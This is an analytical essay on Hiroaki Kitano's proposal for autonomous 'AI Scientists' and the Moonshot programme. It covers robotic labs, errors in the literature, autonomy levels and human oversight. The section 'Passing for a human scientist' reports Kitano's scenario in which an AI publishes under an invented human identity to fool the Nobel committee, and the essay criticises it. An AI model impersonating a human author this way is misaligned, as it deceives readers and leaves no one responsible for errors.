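# Hiroaki Kitano's views on how far AI should do science autonomously

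## The 2016 proposal for a machine that makes major discoveries

Hiroaki Kitano is a Japanese computer scientist and systems biologist who has argued since 2016 that AI should make major scientific discoveries itself, as well as help researchers with theirs. He received a doctorate in computer science from Kyoto University in 1991 and later helped to define systems biology, which studies living things as networks of interacting parts. He is also the founding president of the federation behind RoboCup, a contest whose goal is a team of humanoid robots that can beat the football World Cup winners by 2050. He joined Sony Computer Science Laboratories (Sony CSL) in 1993, has run it since 2011, and was chief technology officer of the Sony group from April 2022 to March 2025. According to his official Sony CSL biography, *Hiroaki Kitano*, he is now president and chief executive of the laboratories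 and Chief Technology Fellow of Sony Group. He still held the group title on 19 November 2026, when Nature Japan named him as a judge in its announcement of the *2027 Sony Women in Technology Award with Nature* finalists.

The central question in Kitano's proposals is how much a machine decides. An automated machine carries out steps that people have specified, while an autonomous one decides what to investigate, how to investigate it, or both. In a closed loop, a system proposes a hypothesis, tests it by experiment and uses the result to choose the next hypothesis. This can involve very little autonomy. The robot scientist Adam closed the loop in yeast genetics, but Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, classed it as automated only, because people had designed both its problem and its procedure.

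The proposal first appeared in the spring of 2016, when Kitano (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond*, called for an AI system whose biomedical discoveries would be "worthy of a Nobel Prize and far beyond". He wrote that scientific discovery was still a cottage industry, and he wanted it to go through an industrial revolution. He set no deadline there and used the word "autonomous" only to describe RoboCup's footballers. The 2050 date and the demand for autonomous discovery come from a companion paper published in Japanese in March 2016, *The Day AI Wins the Nobel Prize and the Future of Humanity*. The Japanese government later issued it in English as an appendix to Kitano, Kobayashi and colleagues' *Proposals from Visionary Council*. Kitano chose the prize because everyone understands what level of discovery it stands for, not because winning it was his goal.

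### What human researchers cannot take in

Kitano's argument starts from his view that biology has already reached the limits of the human mind. More than a million papers come out each year, and nobody can read even those relevant to a single speciality. He calls this the information horizon, by analogy with the cosmic horizon beyond which light never reaches an observer. He had met this problem in mapping the cell's signalling systems. For each map, a team had to search hundreds of papers by hand, sometimes more than a thousand, and then could not keep the map up to date.

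Reading every paper would not be enough, because papers leave out information. Kitano's example is a sentence from a study of yeast mating, "the Far1-Cdc24 complex is exported from the nucleus by Msn5", which omits the destination. A cell biologist will know from general knowledge that it is the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. But proteins exist in several chemically modified forms, and neither the sentence nor general knowledge shows whether every form of the complex leaves the nucleus or whether every form of Msn5 can carry it. The reader has to search other papers or guess, and guesses end up recorded in databases as facts.

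The categories people use are another source of error. Doctors and biologists sort what they see into classes coarse enough to talk about, such as low, middle and high, but the real boundaries are irregular, so these classes always include some wrong cases and miss some right ones. Kitano cites rare diseases that took decades to diagnose and were misdiagnosed at first in almost 40 percent of cases. In the companion paper, he applies the problem to drug trials. If one disease name covers twenty or so subtypes with different causes, a drug that cures one subtype will fail in most of the trial's patients and appear ineffective. Finer classes would help, though people might find them meaningless. Language adds another bias, since two observers can describe the same phenomenon in different words. Some of what the papers report is also contradictory or false.

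All this makes a good case for machines that read, store and classify, but a weaker one for machines that discover. Kitano needs a separate argument for discovery because, as he writes, broad and consistent knowledge "does not automatically lead to new discoveries".

### Asking every question

Scientists who heard of the idea kept asking Kitano whether a machine could have the intuition to ask the right question. He replies by asking why the right question matters. A researcher has one career, a limited budget and competitors, and so can't pursue many ideas that lead nowhere. Without these limits, the choice of question matters much less, because a searcher with enough time eventually reaches the important findings. Accidental discoveries suggest to him that some answers lie where nobody would have thought to look. He therefore hypothesizes that the critical factor in discovery is how many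 hypotheses one can generate and test, including unlikely ones.

Kitano states this conclusion most starkly in the companion paper, where he holds that "asking all the questions" should guarantee that the right one is included. In the English article, he writes that fast generation and testing would greatly reduce the need to ask the right questions, "thereby rendering scientific intuition obsolete".

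Kitano later gave an example of such an accident. An intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used an abnormally high concentration of a chemical, and a thin film formed. The work that followed led to conducting polymers and the 2000 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Kitano treats the mistake as a search that strayed outside its normal range. That seems fair, and a robot testing every concentration would also have made the film. But Shirakawa also noticed that the film was worth pursuing, and generating hypotheses in bulk does not replace that step. Kitano's other example in the same paper, Shinya Yamanaka's discovery of how to turn ordinary cells back into stem cells, fits the argument less well. Yamanaka searched and optimised, as Kitano emphasises, but he was pursuing a well-defined goal whose medical value was obvious from the start.

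Kitano argues that people are bad at recognizing which findings matter. A great discovery may depend on an earlier finding that looks dull, so a search that follows only promising paths can fail to reach it. He would have the machine pursue discoveries "at any level of significance" and let their importance emerge later. This is his best argument for a broad search. It supports testing many hypotheses that a grant committee would reject, but it doesn't support testing all of them.

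The argument also doesn't show that scientists could do without intuition, even if they would need it less. Cheaper tests make asking the right question less important only to the extent that the search can cover the possibilities, and Kitano had doubts about that from the beginning. In the companion paper he concedes that purely random generation would be too wasteful to be practical. Some condition has to restrict it, and choosing that condition means deciding what cannot happen in this world. He leaves open where the first hypotheses should come from. Near the end he allows that his methods would reach only part of the discoveries to be made. In the Japanese original, which the government reprinted in *ビジョナリーからの提案*, he writes *goku ichibu*, "a very small part".

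### The lesson from chess and Go

Kitano cites the history of AI as evidence that large searches succeed against expectation. In 1963 the editors of *Computers and Thought*, an early collection on AI, wrote that brute-force computing "just won't do" for any but trivial problems, and that programs would need human-like rules of thumb. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Kitano attributes the win to computing power that could search millions of moves, a memory of past games, and a learning mechanism that evaluated moves and redirected the search. In speech recognition, statistical models trained on large amounts of data had already overtaken hand-written rules in the 1990s. By 2016 Google DeepMind had developed AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

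AlphaGo, however, is weak evidence for exhaustive search. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, too many for any computer to go through. As Kitano himself describes the program, one neural network learned from records of human games to predict likely next moves, a tree search branched out from those moves, and a second network learned to judge the resulting positions. The program never examined most possible positions. Its trained sense of which moves deserve attention is very close to what players mean by intuition, so AlphaGo shows that a machine can acquire intuition, not that it can do without it. The example fits the abstract of the 2016 article, where Kitano writes that AI may "redefine the nature of scientific intuition", better than it fits the word "obsolete". He puts more weight on AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves, used no human games and became stronger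 than AlphaGo. Its success is evidence that human habits can hold a search back, though AlphaGo Zero also had to learn which moves to examine.

In 2021 Kitano himself described how science differs from games. The space of scientific hypotheses is open-ended and possibly infinite. Scientific descriptions are often vague or wrong, whereas a Go position has exact coordinates. Testing a hypothesis usually requires an experiment, which costs money and takes time, while a program can play another game against itself in moments. He grants that starting from random hypotheses, much as AlphaGo Zero started from random play, is a problem when nobody can define the space of hypotheses.

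Kitano's reply is to begin with molecular mechanisms. He argues that every biological phenomenon results from interactions between molecules, so a system can start with hypotheses about which molecule does what to which, and test those exhaustively. Larger hypotheses can then be broken down into smaller ones. One about a disease process might hold if a second hypothesis holds, or if a third and a fourth both hold, and each of these rests on claims about molecules that a laboratory can check. His model is genome sequencing, where biologists went from studying the genes they thought important to measuring all of them, and found things they had not expected, such as RNA that doesn't code for protein.

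The reply deals fairly well with the open-ended space, because it turns an undefined problem into a large but definite one. It deals less well with the time that measurement takes. Measuring a single interaction in detail is slow, so biologists reserve it for high-priority targets, and the plan depends on robots making it fast. Kitano also concedes that some biological processes make sense only as the behaviour of a whole network, for instance when it switches suddenly from one state to another, and that checking mechanisms one by one will not explain those processes.

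Another difficulty is that the decision to start with molecules is itself a biologist's judgement about where discoveries are likely to be. In 2021 Kitano used the name "AI Scientist" for a system of software and robots that generates hypotheses, tests them and decides what to do next. He admits that such a system "is not free from resource limitation", and he ranks how to sample the space among the most important research problems. Asking the right questions mattered only because resources were scarce, so if they are still scarce, it still matters. The argument then supports only the more modest claim that machines could search far more widely than people can, which is enough for the goal that Kitano set in 2021. He doesn't claim completeness, and asks only that some of the machines' discoveries reach the level of a Nobel Prize.

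### Advanced intelligence

At the end of the 2016 article, Kitano expects AI systems and researchers to make major discoveries together, which he calls "advanced intelligence". He compares this to "advanced chess", which some players took up after Deep Blue's victory and in which a person and a computer play as a team against a similar team. He would also involve the public. FoldIt, an online game released in 2008, had shown that amateurs can contribute to research on protein structure when the problem is turned into a game. At the extreme, he imagines an AI system, rather than a person, coordinating a network of people and other AI systems.

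Kitano never quite explains what the human partners would do if intuition became obsolete. In the companion paper he describes two ways of working, in which a researcher either brings a hypothesis for the system to test or looks through hypotheses the system has generated. The first depends on the kind of hunch he expects to become unnecessary. But he lists both among the useful results to expect on the way to the goal, alongside the warehouse robots that grew out of RoboCup. This suggests that teamwork is a stage and that intuition becomes dispensable only at the end of it. In the English article, however, he does not indicate that the partnership is temporary. The two papers are consistent if "obsolete" means only that hunches will no longer decide which hypotheses get tested, which would leave people plenty of other work, but Kitano does not draw that distinction himself.

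### The Moonshot proposal

Three years later Kitano took the idea to the Japanese government. He sat on the Visionary Council, a small group of experts who advised on goals for the Moonshot Research and Development Program, a state scheme for very ambitious long-term research. His sole-authored submission to the council's third meeting, on 23 May 2019, was titled "Automation of scientific discovery" and proposed the goal "Develop an AI system which autonomously makes Nobel-Prize-worthy discoveries by 2050". The meeting's papers are in the Cabinet Office's *Visionary Council on the Moonshot Research and Development Program (Third Meeting)* (2019). The submission already used the name "Nobel Turing Challenge", two years before the paper of that title, for an attempt to win the prize without anyone finding out that the discoverer is an AI.

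Kitano explained that the word "autonomously" was meant to make the target harder, so that a system for data analysis or precise machine learning would not meet it. He also went further than in 2016. Researchers usually set the questions and AI helps to solve them, he wrote, but an AI might also set its own, based on interests formed by its own experience. He therefore wanted many AI systems with different research histories. A single system with access to all information, he argued, "will not lead to a major discovery". This is hard to reconcile with asking every question. It gives something like curiosity a role again, and Kitano suggests that this may help with a problem that exhaustive search had left open, how to divide up an enormous space and explore it efficiently.

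Kitano also argued that the first country or company to build such a system would gain an overwhelming advantage, and that Japan should make an all-out effort to build one.

The government adopted something milder. The Cabinet Office's *Visionary Council on the Moonshot Research and Development Program (Fourth Meeting)* (2019) lists draft targets on the agenda for 31 July 2019. That December, Kitano presented the council's work at an international symposium in *Areas and Visions for Setting Moonshot Goals* (2019). The closest match to his proposal in the final programme is one clause of a goal about robots. The Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3* sets a 2050 target of an "automated AI robot system that aims to discover impactful scientific principles and ..." and a 2030 target of a system that supports the process of discovery. The goal omits the Nobel Prize and uses "automated" where Kitano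 used "autonomously".

Two projects took up the clause. Kanako Harada of the University of Tokyo led work on robots that carry out difficult experiments alongside scientists. Yoshitaka Ushiku of the company OMRON SINIC X set out to build AI robots that run a research loop in dialogue with people. He kept the old ambition but made it cooperative, with humans and AI together producing "Nobel Prize-level research by 2050". The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which runs the goal, now lists both as past projects in its *Moonshot Goal 3*. In late 2025 the incoming director, Yasuo Kuniyoshi, refocused the second five years on general-purpose humanoid robots. His revised targets for 2030, in JST's *Moonshot Goal3 PD's policy*, leave out scientific discovery and include "scientific experiments" only as one example of a task a humanoid might perform. The projects JST selected in fiscal 2026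 cover topics such as care work, construction sites, farming and robotic touch, and none aims at scientific discovery.

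## Closed-loop laboratories and unreliable published results

The broad search Kitano wants would produce far more hypotheses than people could test by hand, and it would start from published papers that are partly wrong. His 2021 paper contains his most detailed design for a system that could handle both problems.

### From hypotheses to experiments

The system Kitano describes would generate and test many related hypotheses together, rather than a single claim that one particular protein activates another. Each set would be large enough to cover one region of the hypothesis space (all the hypotheses anyone could propose about a subject).

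In Kitano's diagram, the system must settle hypothesis sets A and B before it can settle set C. In an invented example, C might contain claims about which chain of signals drives a tumour, A claims about which proteins bind to each other, and B claims about how fast they react. Starting from C, the system works out that it needs A and B first, then lists the data each requires, which in the diagram is one data set for A and two for B. It takes what it can from databases and runs automated experiments to get the rest. Every hypothesis in A and B gets a verdict or a score based on the results, and the system then tests C on that basis.

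The scores matter because a conclusion becomes less certain with each uncertain claim it depends on. If a conclusion needs ten claims to be true, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only 35 percent. Kitano is therefore right to demand that experiments be precise as well as fast.

Kitano considers a hypothesis verified, though never finally proven, if it has survived every attempt to refute it so far. For him, knowledge differs from hypothesis only in how much confidence the tests justify. The system therefore records every test, including tests of hypotheses it rejected. When an assumption changes, it automatically re-evaluates the hypotheses that depended on it.

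### The horizon problem

Kitano tests whole sets to avoid what he calls the horizon problem, in which a search that follows only promising paths misses a major discovery. This is separate from the information horizon that limits a scientist's reading. Such a search works if every step looks more important than the last. But suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the steps score 4, 2 and 1 out of ten for expected importance and the discovery they lead to scores 9. A search that drops everything below 3 would stop at the second step and miss the discovery.

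Kitano admits that nobody has a rigorous way to estimate such scores. Citation counts might work, but they can favour short-term popularity. His example from drug discovery is more concrete. A protein with few known interactions has only a small chance of being a useful drug target, so a company choosing one target at a time would pass it over. But there are so many of these proteins that testing them all might turn up plenty of targets. This would be worthwhile only if each test were cheap, which is why so much of the plan depends on robots.

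### Adam and Eve

The closest existing systems were Adam and Eve, two "robot scientists" from computer scientist Ross King's group. Adam worked with yeast, looking for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes, whose activity is known but whose genes have not been identified. According to King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Adam stored background knowledge and competing hypotheses in formal logic. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, carried them out with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Eve screened compounds as possible drugs for neglected diseases, using each round of results to choose what to test next. It identified a compound developed against cancer as a possible malaria drug.

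Kitano describes both Adam and Eve as "highly automated, but not autonomous". King calls Adam "fully autonomous", though he lists its confinement to a narrow domain as its main limitation. They hardly disagree about what Adam did, but they define autonomy differently. King's scale has a level for machines that choose and run experiments on a question people have set, whereas Kitano wants the word to mean more than that. Adam did choose which experiment to run next, so "not autonomous" is a little harsh, but people chose what it studied.

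Kitano made a different complaint in the 2016 companion paper, that King's system mostly automated pipetting and lacked robot arms for delicate work. He preferred the approach of Tohru Natsume's group at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, which had shown that robots could make experiments much more precise. He expected less noise to let biologists detect molecular behaviour they had been missing.

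### How much of a laboratory robots can run

As evidence that automation could spread quickly, Kitano writes that commercially available robots could automate 86–89 percent of the experimental protocols in 1,628 papers. The figure comes from a literature survey, which he misreads. Groth and Cox (2017), in *Indicators for the use of robotic labs in basic biomedical research*, searched the text of those papers for methods that two commercial robotic laboratories offered or were about to offer. They found that 86 or 89 percent of the papers, depending on the text-mining tool, mentioned at least one such method. A paper counts towards this figure if it uses the polymerase chain reaction, a routine way of copying DNA, even if people have to do everything else by hand.

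Groth and Cox also measured how much of each paper the robots could cover:

| Methods in the paper that a robotic laboratory offers | Papers, first tool | Papers, second tool |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 86% | 89% |
| At least half | 56% | 11% |
| At least three quarters | 15% | 0.2% |
| All | 3% | under 0.05% |

A closed loop needs something close to the bottom row, since a single manual step stops the cycle until someone does it. Under 0.05 percent of 1,628 papers is less than one paper.

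Groth and Cox think they undercounted, with some reason, since their procedure treated "immunoblotting" as a manual method although the robotic laboratories offered Western blotting, which is a form of it. But they warn that their method cannot show how the steps of a protocol connect, for instance how material gets from one machine to the next, and that papers often omit steps every trained researcher knows. The study gives better support to another of Kitano's remarks, that much will depend on integrating the separate processes.

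Specialists still differ on how far automation can go. *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot* (2022) holds that engineers can now automate almost any manual experimental method. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who has built virtual laboratories, was more cautious. He told the journalist Peter Hall in September 2026 that automated laboratories could still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals was much harder. Hall also reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that existing facilities can be prohibitively expensive. Automating most laboratories may be impractical even if nearly any single method can be automated.

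### 143 conditions out of 200 million

Kitano's other example is a robotic system that found good conditions for growing retinal cells "after searching 200 million possible parameter combinations". He was citing a preprint of a study later published as *Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine* (Kanda, Tsuzuki, Natsume and colleagues, 2022). The robot physically tested 143 combinations, about one in every 1.4 million.

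The researchers wanted to turn stem cells into retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that supports the retina. They chose seven things to vary, including the dose of a reagent, the length of an enzyme treatment and the force of the pipetting, and set the range for each. The robot then grew cells under 48 conditions in each of three rounds, which took about 40 days each. One condition was lost to an experimental fault. Because these cells turn brown as they mature, the system scored each condition by how much of the dish was pigmented.

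Between rounds, a program chose the next conditions by Bayesian optimization. It fitted a statistical model to the results so far, estimated where further tests would bring the most progress, and varied its choices so that they were not all nearly the same. In a final comparison, the best condition scored 0.81, against 0.43 for the conditions used before the search, an improvement of 88 percent.

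The program sampled the space very well. Testing every combination with the same equipment would have taken more than 400,000 years. "Searching" is a defensible word for what the program did, since its model covered the whole space, but the study is not evidence for exhaustive testing. The method is also poorly suited to the horizon problem, because Bayesian optimization concentrates on the places where it expects improvement. This works when similar conditions give similar results, so that each test also gives information about nearby conditions. It could easily miss an excellent condition surrounded by poor ones.

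People also decided what counted as success. Kanda and colleagues acknowledge that pigmentation does not fully measure the cells' quality, and they checked marker genes and secreted proteins separately. *Implementing robotics and artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the study, praises the system but notes that it does not yet work from end to end.

Before the search began, Kanda and colleagues had transferred the manual protocol to the robot, and too few of the cells had developed as intended. They suspected that the protocol left out physical details, including hand movements that nobody had recorded. Another laboratory following the same written protocol could have the same problem.

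### Errors, fabrications and rival knowledge graphs

Kitano does not trust the literature his machine would have to learn from. He writes that it contains "substantial errors, missing information, and even fabrications", and that there is too much of it for people to check by hand. According to the companion paper, this problem is new for a grand challenge in AI. A football robot may have noisy sensors, but nobody deliberately gives it false readings. Kitano called the problem of drawing conclusions from such material "twilight zone reasoning".

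Kitano's remedy for new experiments is automation. A robot can repeat a procedure closely and log what it did. In the retinal study, the log lists each job's start and end times, the number of commands and any errors. Automation should reduce variation from careless or undocumented work, but it will not remove the natural variation between cells and individuals, which he wants to treat separately as a real property of living things.

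In 2016 he went further and suggested that robotic laboratories could save all their data automatically, including results that would otherwise go unreported. He suggested that combining this with a blockchain, a shared ledger whose old entries are very hard to change unnoticed, could become a fundamental solution to fabrication. That is too optimistic, because a blockchain can show that someone altered a result after recording it, but not that the first entry was true or that the tube was correctly labelled. Sending readings straight from the instrument to the archive would make cheating harder, with or without a blockchain. Neither measure helps with papers already in print.

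To handle contradictory published results, Kitano proposes a knowledge graph, a database that stores statements as links between things. Suppose, to invent an example, that the graph contains the statement "protein A activates protein B" and a new paper reports that A blocks B. The system splits the graph into two versions, each consistent within itself, and continues to reason with both. Each version has a probability that changes as evidence comes in. If later data show that A activates B in liver cells and blocks it in nerve cells, the versions merge and each statement is limited to its cell type. If the data show that one of the experiments was faulty, the version built on it is removed.

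This is a sensible way to treat disagreement, and better than a database that overwrites old answers with new ones. But the number of versions is a problem. Thirty unrelated disagreements, each with two sides, allow more than a billion combinations, and the biomedical literature has far more than thirty. Kitano accepts that there would be very many versions and points to existing software methods for tracking which conclusions depend on which assumptions. These methods can organise the disagreements, but settling them usually takes new experiments.

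### Three dissenting papers in a thousand

The companion paper shows how hard these disagreements are to judge with an example Kitano calls the minority report. In it, three of 1,000 papers on a subject report something different from the rest. The three could be wrong, or they could describe something that happens only in special circumstances. Few people would notice them, since hardly anybody reads 1,000 papers. Even a machine that noticed them could not tell whether to believe them without knowing how often papers are wrong.

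Kitano gives no error rate, so the rates here are invented. If 1 percent of papers err in this particular way, error alone would produce about ten dissenting papers, so three mean nothing. If the rate is one in 1,000, chance produces three or more about 8 percent of the time, which makes three suggestive at most. If it is only one in 10,000, chance produces three or more about 0.015 percent of the time, and the dissenting papers are worth investigating seriously.

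Even then, 0.015 percent is how often errors alone would produce at least three dissenting papers, not the probability that these three are wrong. A machine that examined 10,000 such subjects would raise one or two false alarms of this kind on average, so a broad search needs a stricter standard than a scientist needs for a single question.

The calculation also assumes that errors in the papers are independent. Three papers from one laboratory, or three that used the same contaminated cells, may all contain the same mistake. If one paper in 10,000 is still wrong on average, but errors always occur in groups of three with a common cause, the chance of finding three dissenting papers rises from 0.015 percent to about 3 percent. Agreement among the other 997 papers is also weaker evidence if they all relied on the same faulty test.

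The remedy is to repeat the experiment, preferably with different materials. Robots could make this cheaper, which may be the most useful way they can help. Choosing which experiments to repeat and reading the original papers correctly would still be difficult. *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot* reported in 2022 that text-mining programs could not yet extract all the essential experimental details from papers.

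### Whether testing sets the pace

Kitano calls the cycle of generating and verifying hypotheses the "rate-limiting factor" of the whole process, and says the speed and accuracy of experiments will determine whether the challenge succeeds. If he is right, making ideas easier to generate without making experiments faster should leave scientists with more and more untested ideas.

There is now some evidence of this. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

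These results fit Kitano's claim but are a fairly weak test of it. They are scientists' own impressions, and the online panels used to recruit them may have included too many frequent AI users. A growing backlog also shows only that ideas are arriving faster than they can be tested, not that they are worth testing. Checking takes time away from the laboratory too. Hall reports that 89 percent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output. Codreanu and colleagues also found a tilt towards safer questions, the opposite of the exploration of unpromising areas that Kitano hoped machines would encourage.

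The limit matters more in some fields than in others. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) observes that generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates has worked in mathematics and program search, where checking them takes almost no time or money. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and provides only part of the information the researcher wants. So Kitano seems to be right about the bottleneck, but it also makes his preferred method hardest to use in biomedicine, the field he chose for it.

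Faster robots would have limited benefit because cells take time to grow. The retinal study took 185 days, during which the robot worked for 995 hours, less than a quarter of the time. For most of the rest, the cells were growing. More robots and smaller samples would allow more tests in parallel, and Kitano recommends miniaturised equipment partly for that reason, but the cells would still take as long to mature. Another option is to learn more from each test. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments remain the slowest step, AI can compare earlier results with the proposed hypotheses to improve the design of the next experiment. The retinal search gained its speed in much the same way, by choosing 143 conditions well.

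### Errors that robots repeat

Repeating an experiment reduces random error but not errors that all the runs share. If each run has its own random error, averaging 100 runs cuts that error to a tenth. But if the incubator is a degree too warm because its thermometer is wrong, all 100 runs will be a degree too warm, the log will record the wrong temperature each time, and averaging won't correct the error. Because the results will vary little, they will also look more trustworthy than a human researcher's more scattered results.

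The same is true of a badly chosen measure of success or a mislabelled cell line. Sharing protocols like computer code makes it easier for other laboratories to repeat an experiment, but they will also copy any flaw in the protocol. King is far more enthusiastic than worried about these machines, but he warns that they could "automate error". He wants results reproduced by independent laboratories with different systems, "not merely repeated on the same platform".

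Kitano's rival knowledge graphs offer little protection against shared errors, because the graph splits only when findings conflict. If every laboratory uses the same robot, reagents and protocol, they may all make the same mistake, and their findings won't conflict. If only one laboratory used different equipment, the three dissenting papers might all come from it.

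## What Kitano leaves to human scientists, and the risks he names

By 2021, Kitano wanted AI to do nearly all of a scientist's job. That affects whether a person would still be the one to suspect a mistake shared by every laboratory's robots, which has to happen before anyone can correct it. Kitano split the Nobel Turing Challenge into two goals. The first is a system that does research with a high degree of autonomy and makes discoveries continuously and at scale. The second is a system that chooses strategically what to study and explains its results, in papers or by other means. It would have to explain a discovery's value, the methods and reasoning behind it, its applications and its consequences for society.

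If a robotic laboratory found a hundred drug targets a month but could not explain any of them, it would meet only the goal of discovery at scale. Kitano writes that a machine that met both goals would be "(almost) comparable to the top-level human scientist", but he does not explain the "almost".

Kitano doubts that complete autonomy is possible, but other descriptions of the Challenge go further than he does. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *AI Development for Scientific Discovery* (2020), a notice for a talk by Ayodeji Coker of the US Office of Naval Research Global, calls for "highly (if not fully) autonomous" AI scientists. Semafor's *AI may soon make Nobel-level discovery, scientists predict* (2025) describes a prize for a machine that oversees an entire research project, though Kitano's paper offers no prize.

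### Passing for a human scientist

Kitano leaves open whether such a machine would behave like a human scientist. If it did, he thinks it would probably pass the Feigenbaum Test, a variant of the Turing Test. In the Turing Test, a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Feigenbaum (2003), in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, praised the test's clarity but objected that the judge has to combine the many dimensions of human intelligence into one verdict. In his variant, the machine has to pass for an expert in a single field, such as chemistry.

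Kitano imagines this happening outside any formal test. Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, made a decisive contribution that people took seriously without knowing who he was. A developer could likewise make up a researcher, register an ORCID iD (an identifier that scientists attach to their papers) and let an AI Scientist publish under the researcher's name. Kitano would consider the Challenge practically achieved once the Nobel committee is "alerted for any confusion on potential recipients".

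This is a strange measure of success for someone so worried about fabrication in the literature, because the invented researcher would also be a fabrication. Readers who found an error would not know whom to hold responsible. Fooling the committee also wouldn't prove autonomy, because a person could be secretly directing the machine. Kitano suggests only that someone might develop a system for detecting AI Scientists, which he compares to the interrogation of an android in the film *Blade Runner*.

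The scenario also reverses his earlier position. By 2019 he had put Turing in the challenge's name, but in 2016 he had contrasted the challenge with the Turing Test because he wanted abilities beyond the human level. In the companion paper, he wrote that anyone who wants an AI that is just like a person can hire a person. He added that a truly humanlike machine might also make humanlike mistakes.

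### From tool to choosing its own questions

Kitano expects AI systems for science to become more automated first and more autonomous later. At the tool stage, AI does isolated jobs, such as classifying images, following full instructions from a scientist. At the assistant stage, software and robots carry out complex tasks that people have defined in advance. He places Adam and Eve at this stage. At the semi-autonomous stage, people tell the system what to investigate, but it works out how, including which hypotheses to test first and which protocols to use. At the last stage, the system also decides what to investigate next.

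Kitano acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how to build that last kind of system. It might start from a very broad goal and look for several ways to reach it, or work outwards from discoveries it has already made. He expects the move from automation to autonomy to be one of the hardest parts of the project. In an October 2023 talk, summarised in the National Academies' *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2024), he again put automating the laboratory first, followed by giving the machines autonomy "at appropriate levels".

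Much depends on the instruction given to a semi-autonomous system. Kitano's example of a difficult but workable instruction is to find protocols that turn one type of body cell into another. The system could then choose the source and target cells, the chemicals or proteins to try and the way to analyse the results. Instructions to cure cancer, extend human life to 150 years or minimise climate change would be too abstract, at least at first.

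He doesn't explain the difference, but part of it is that a laboratory can check whether a dish contains cells of type Y, while "cure cancer" doesn't specify which cancer to treat, what counts as a cure or which side effects are acceptable. Experiments can't settle some of these questions because they are about values. The people who turn such an aim into a workable instruction would still be doing an important part of the science.

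A finer scale grew out of a workshop on the Challenge at the Alan Turing Institute in London in February 2020. In *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation*, a Japanese preprint, Koichi Takahashi of RIKEN, a research institute in Japan, ranks systems from 0 to 6 by how much people still have to specify. He thanks Kitano for comments, but the scale is his own. The last column below gives the nearest of Kitano's stages, which Kitano defines more loosely.

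| Level | What the machine does | What people supply | Nearest stage in Kitano's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculates | The program | Tool |
| 1 | Searches a closed system, such as a board game | The search space and a way to score solutions | Tool |
| 2 | Searches by running experiments | The search range and a way to score solutions | Instructed assistant |
| 3 | Generates and tests hypotheses of a fixed form | The form of the model, a way to build the first one and a measure of useful information | Instructed assistant |
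| 4 | Also chooses the form of its hypotheses | The subject and a measure of useful information | Semi-autonomous |
| 5 | Plans and carries out research for a given purpose | The purpose | Semi-autonomous |
| 6 | Sets its own purpose | Nothing | Chooses its own questions |

Takahashi illustrates level 4 with the discovery of Neptune. Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit, and astronomers explained this by proposing a planet that nobody had seen. A level 3 system could only have adjusted a model whose form people had already fixed.

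Takahashi puts the robotic search for retinal cells at level 2 on the scale because people had set the search range and the score. Kitano's instruction is also to turn one cell type into another, but he would leave most of those choices to the machine, which puts his version closer to level 5.

Takahashi rates autonomy separately from ability. A level 6 system could be a superintelligence or an artificial cell that processes simple signals to survive. A machine that chooses its own questions may therefore choose poor ones, but Kitano's Challenge requires it to choose well.

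### Problem solver and explorer

Kitano sees two roles for an AI Scientist. As a problem solver, it works on what its owners and other stakeholders value, and he expects larger investments to go to problems that promise high returns. As an explorer, it searches areas that look unimportant, in the hope that something there will eventually lead to a major discovery. He thinks some institutions may let their systems explore in "free-run" mode, with very high autonomy.

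He considers the problem solver less likely to make unexpected discoveries because people define its problems in advance. Researchers who expect a particular result sometimes miss what someone without that expectation would notice. Human goals would also bring back his horizon problem.

This is plausible, but a fixed goal does not have to mean a narrow search. A system trying to turn X into Y could test very odd conditions, and Kitano wants exhaustive search in both roles. The greater danger is that the owner ignores a surprising result because it has nothing to do with Y. His rule that the system must record every test would help if a person or another machine went back through the records with different questions.

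Even in free-run mode, Kitano writes, "completely autonomous may not be achievable", because the owner's intentions will influence how the system runs. He gives no examples, but the owner pays for the robots, buys the reagents and chooses the databases, and a laboratory equipped only for yeast won't discover much about neurons. He is right, but this kind of influence falls well short of control. Human scientists also depend on funders and equipment, and they still make discoveries that their funders neither expected nor wanted.

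### Command, monitoring and responsibility

Kitano describes the AI Scientist as a human-in-the-loop system. He writes that its components do not all have to be software or hardware, and that a human expert in a subject can serve as one if he or she can interface with the rest. Other people command and monitor the system, and he considers this important for preventing misuse.

In Kitano's view, the researchers who run an AI Scientist also keep the intellectual property, because they decide to run it, monitor its progress and are responsible for the outcome. He cites no law. His reasons are better grounds for holding the researchers responsible for harm than for giving them ownership of a discovery. If a free-running system finds a drug that nobody was looking for, the researchers may have done little more than start it and watch.

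Watching these systems may also be harder than Kitano suggests. In the companion paper, he foresaw a machine that accumulates knowledge faster than humanity can understand it. The Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, where he leads a research unit, later interviewed him about the 2021 paper. In the interview, *When robots become researchers*, he estimates that a person can do perhaps ten or twenty high-precision analyses a day, while a machine could do a thousand a day for three years.

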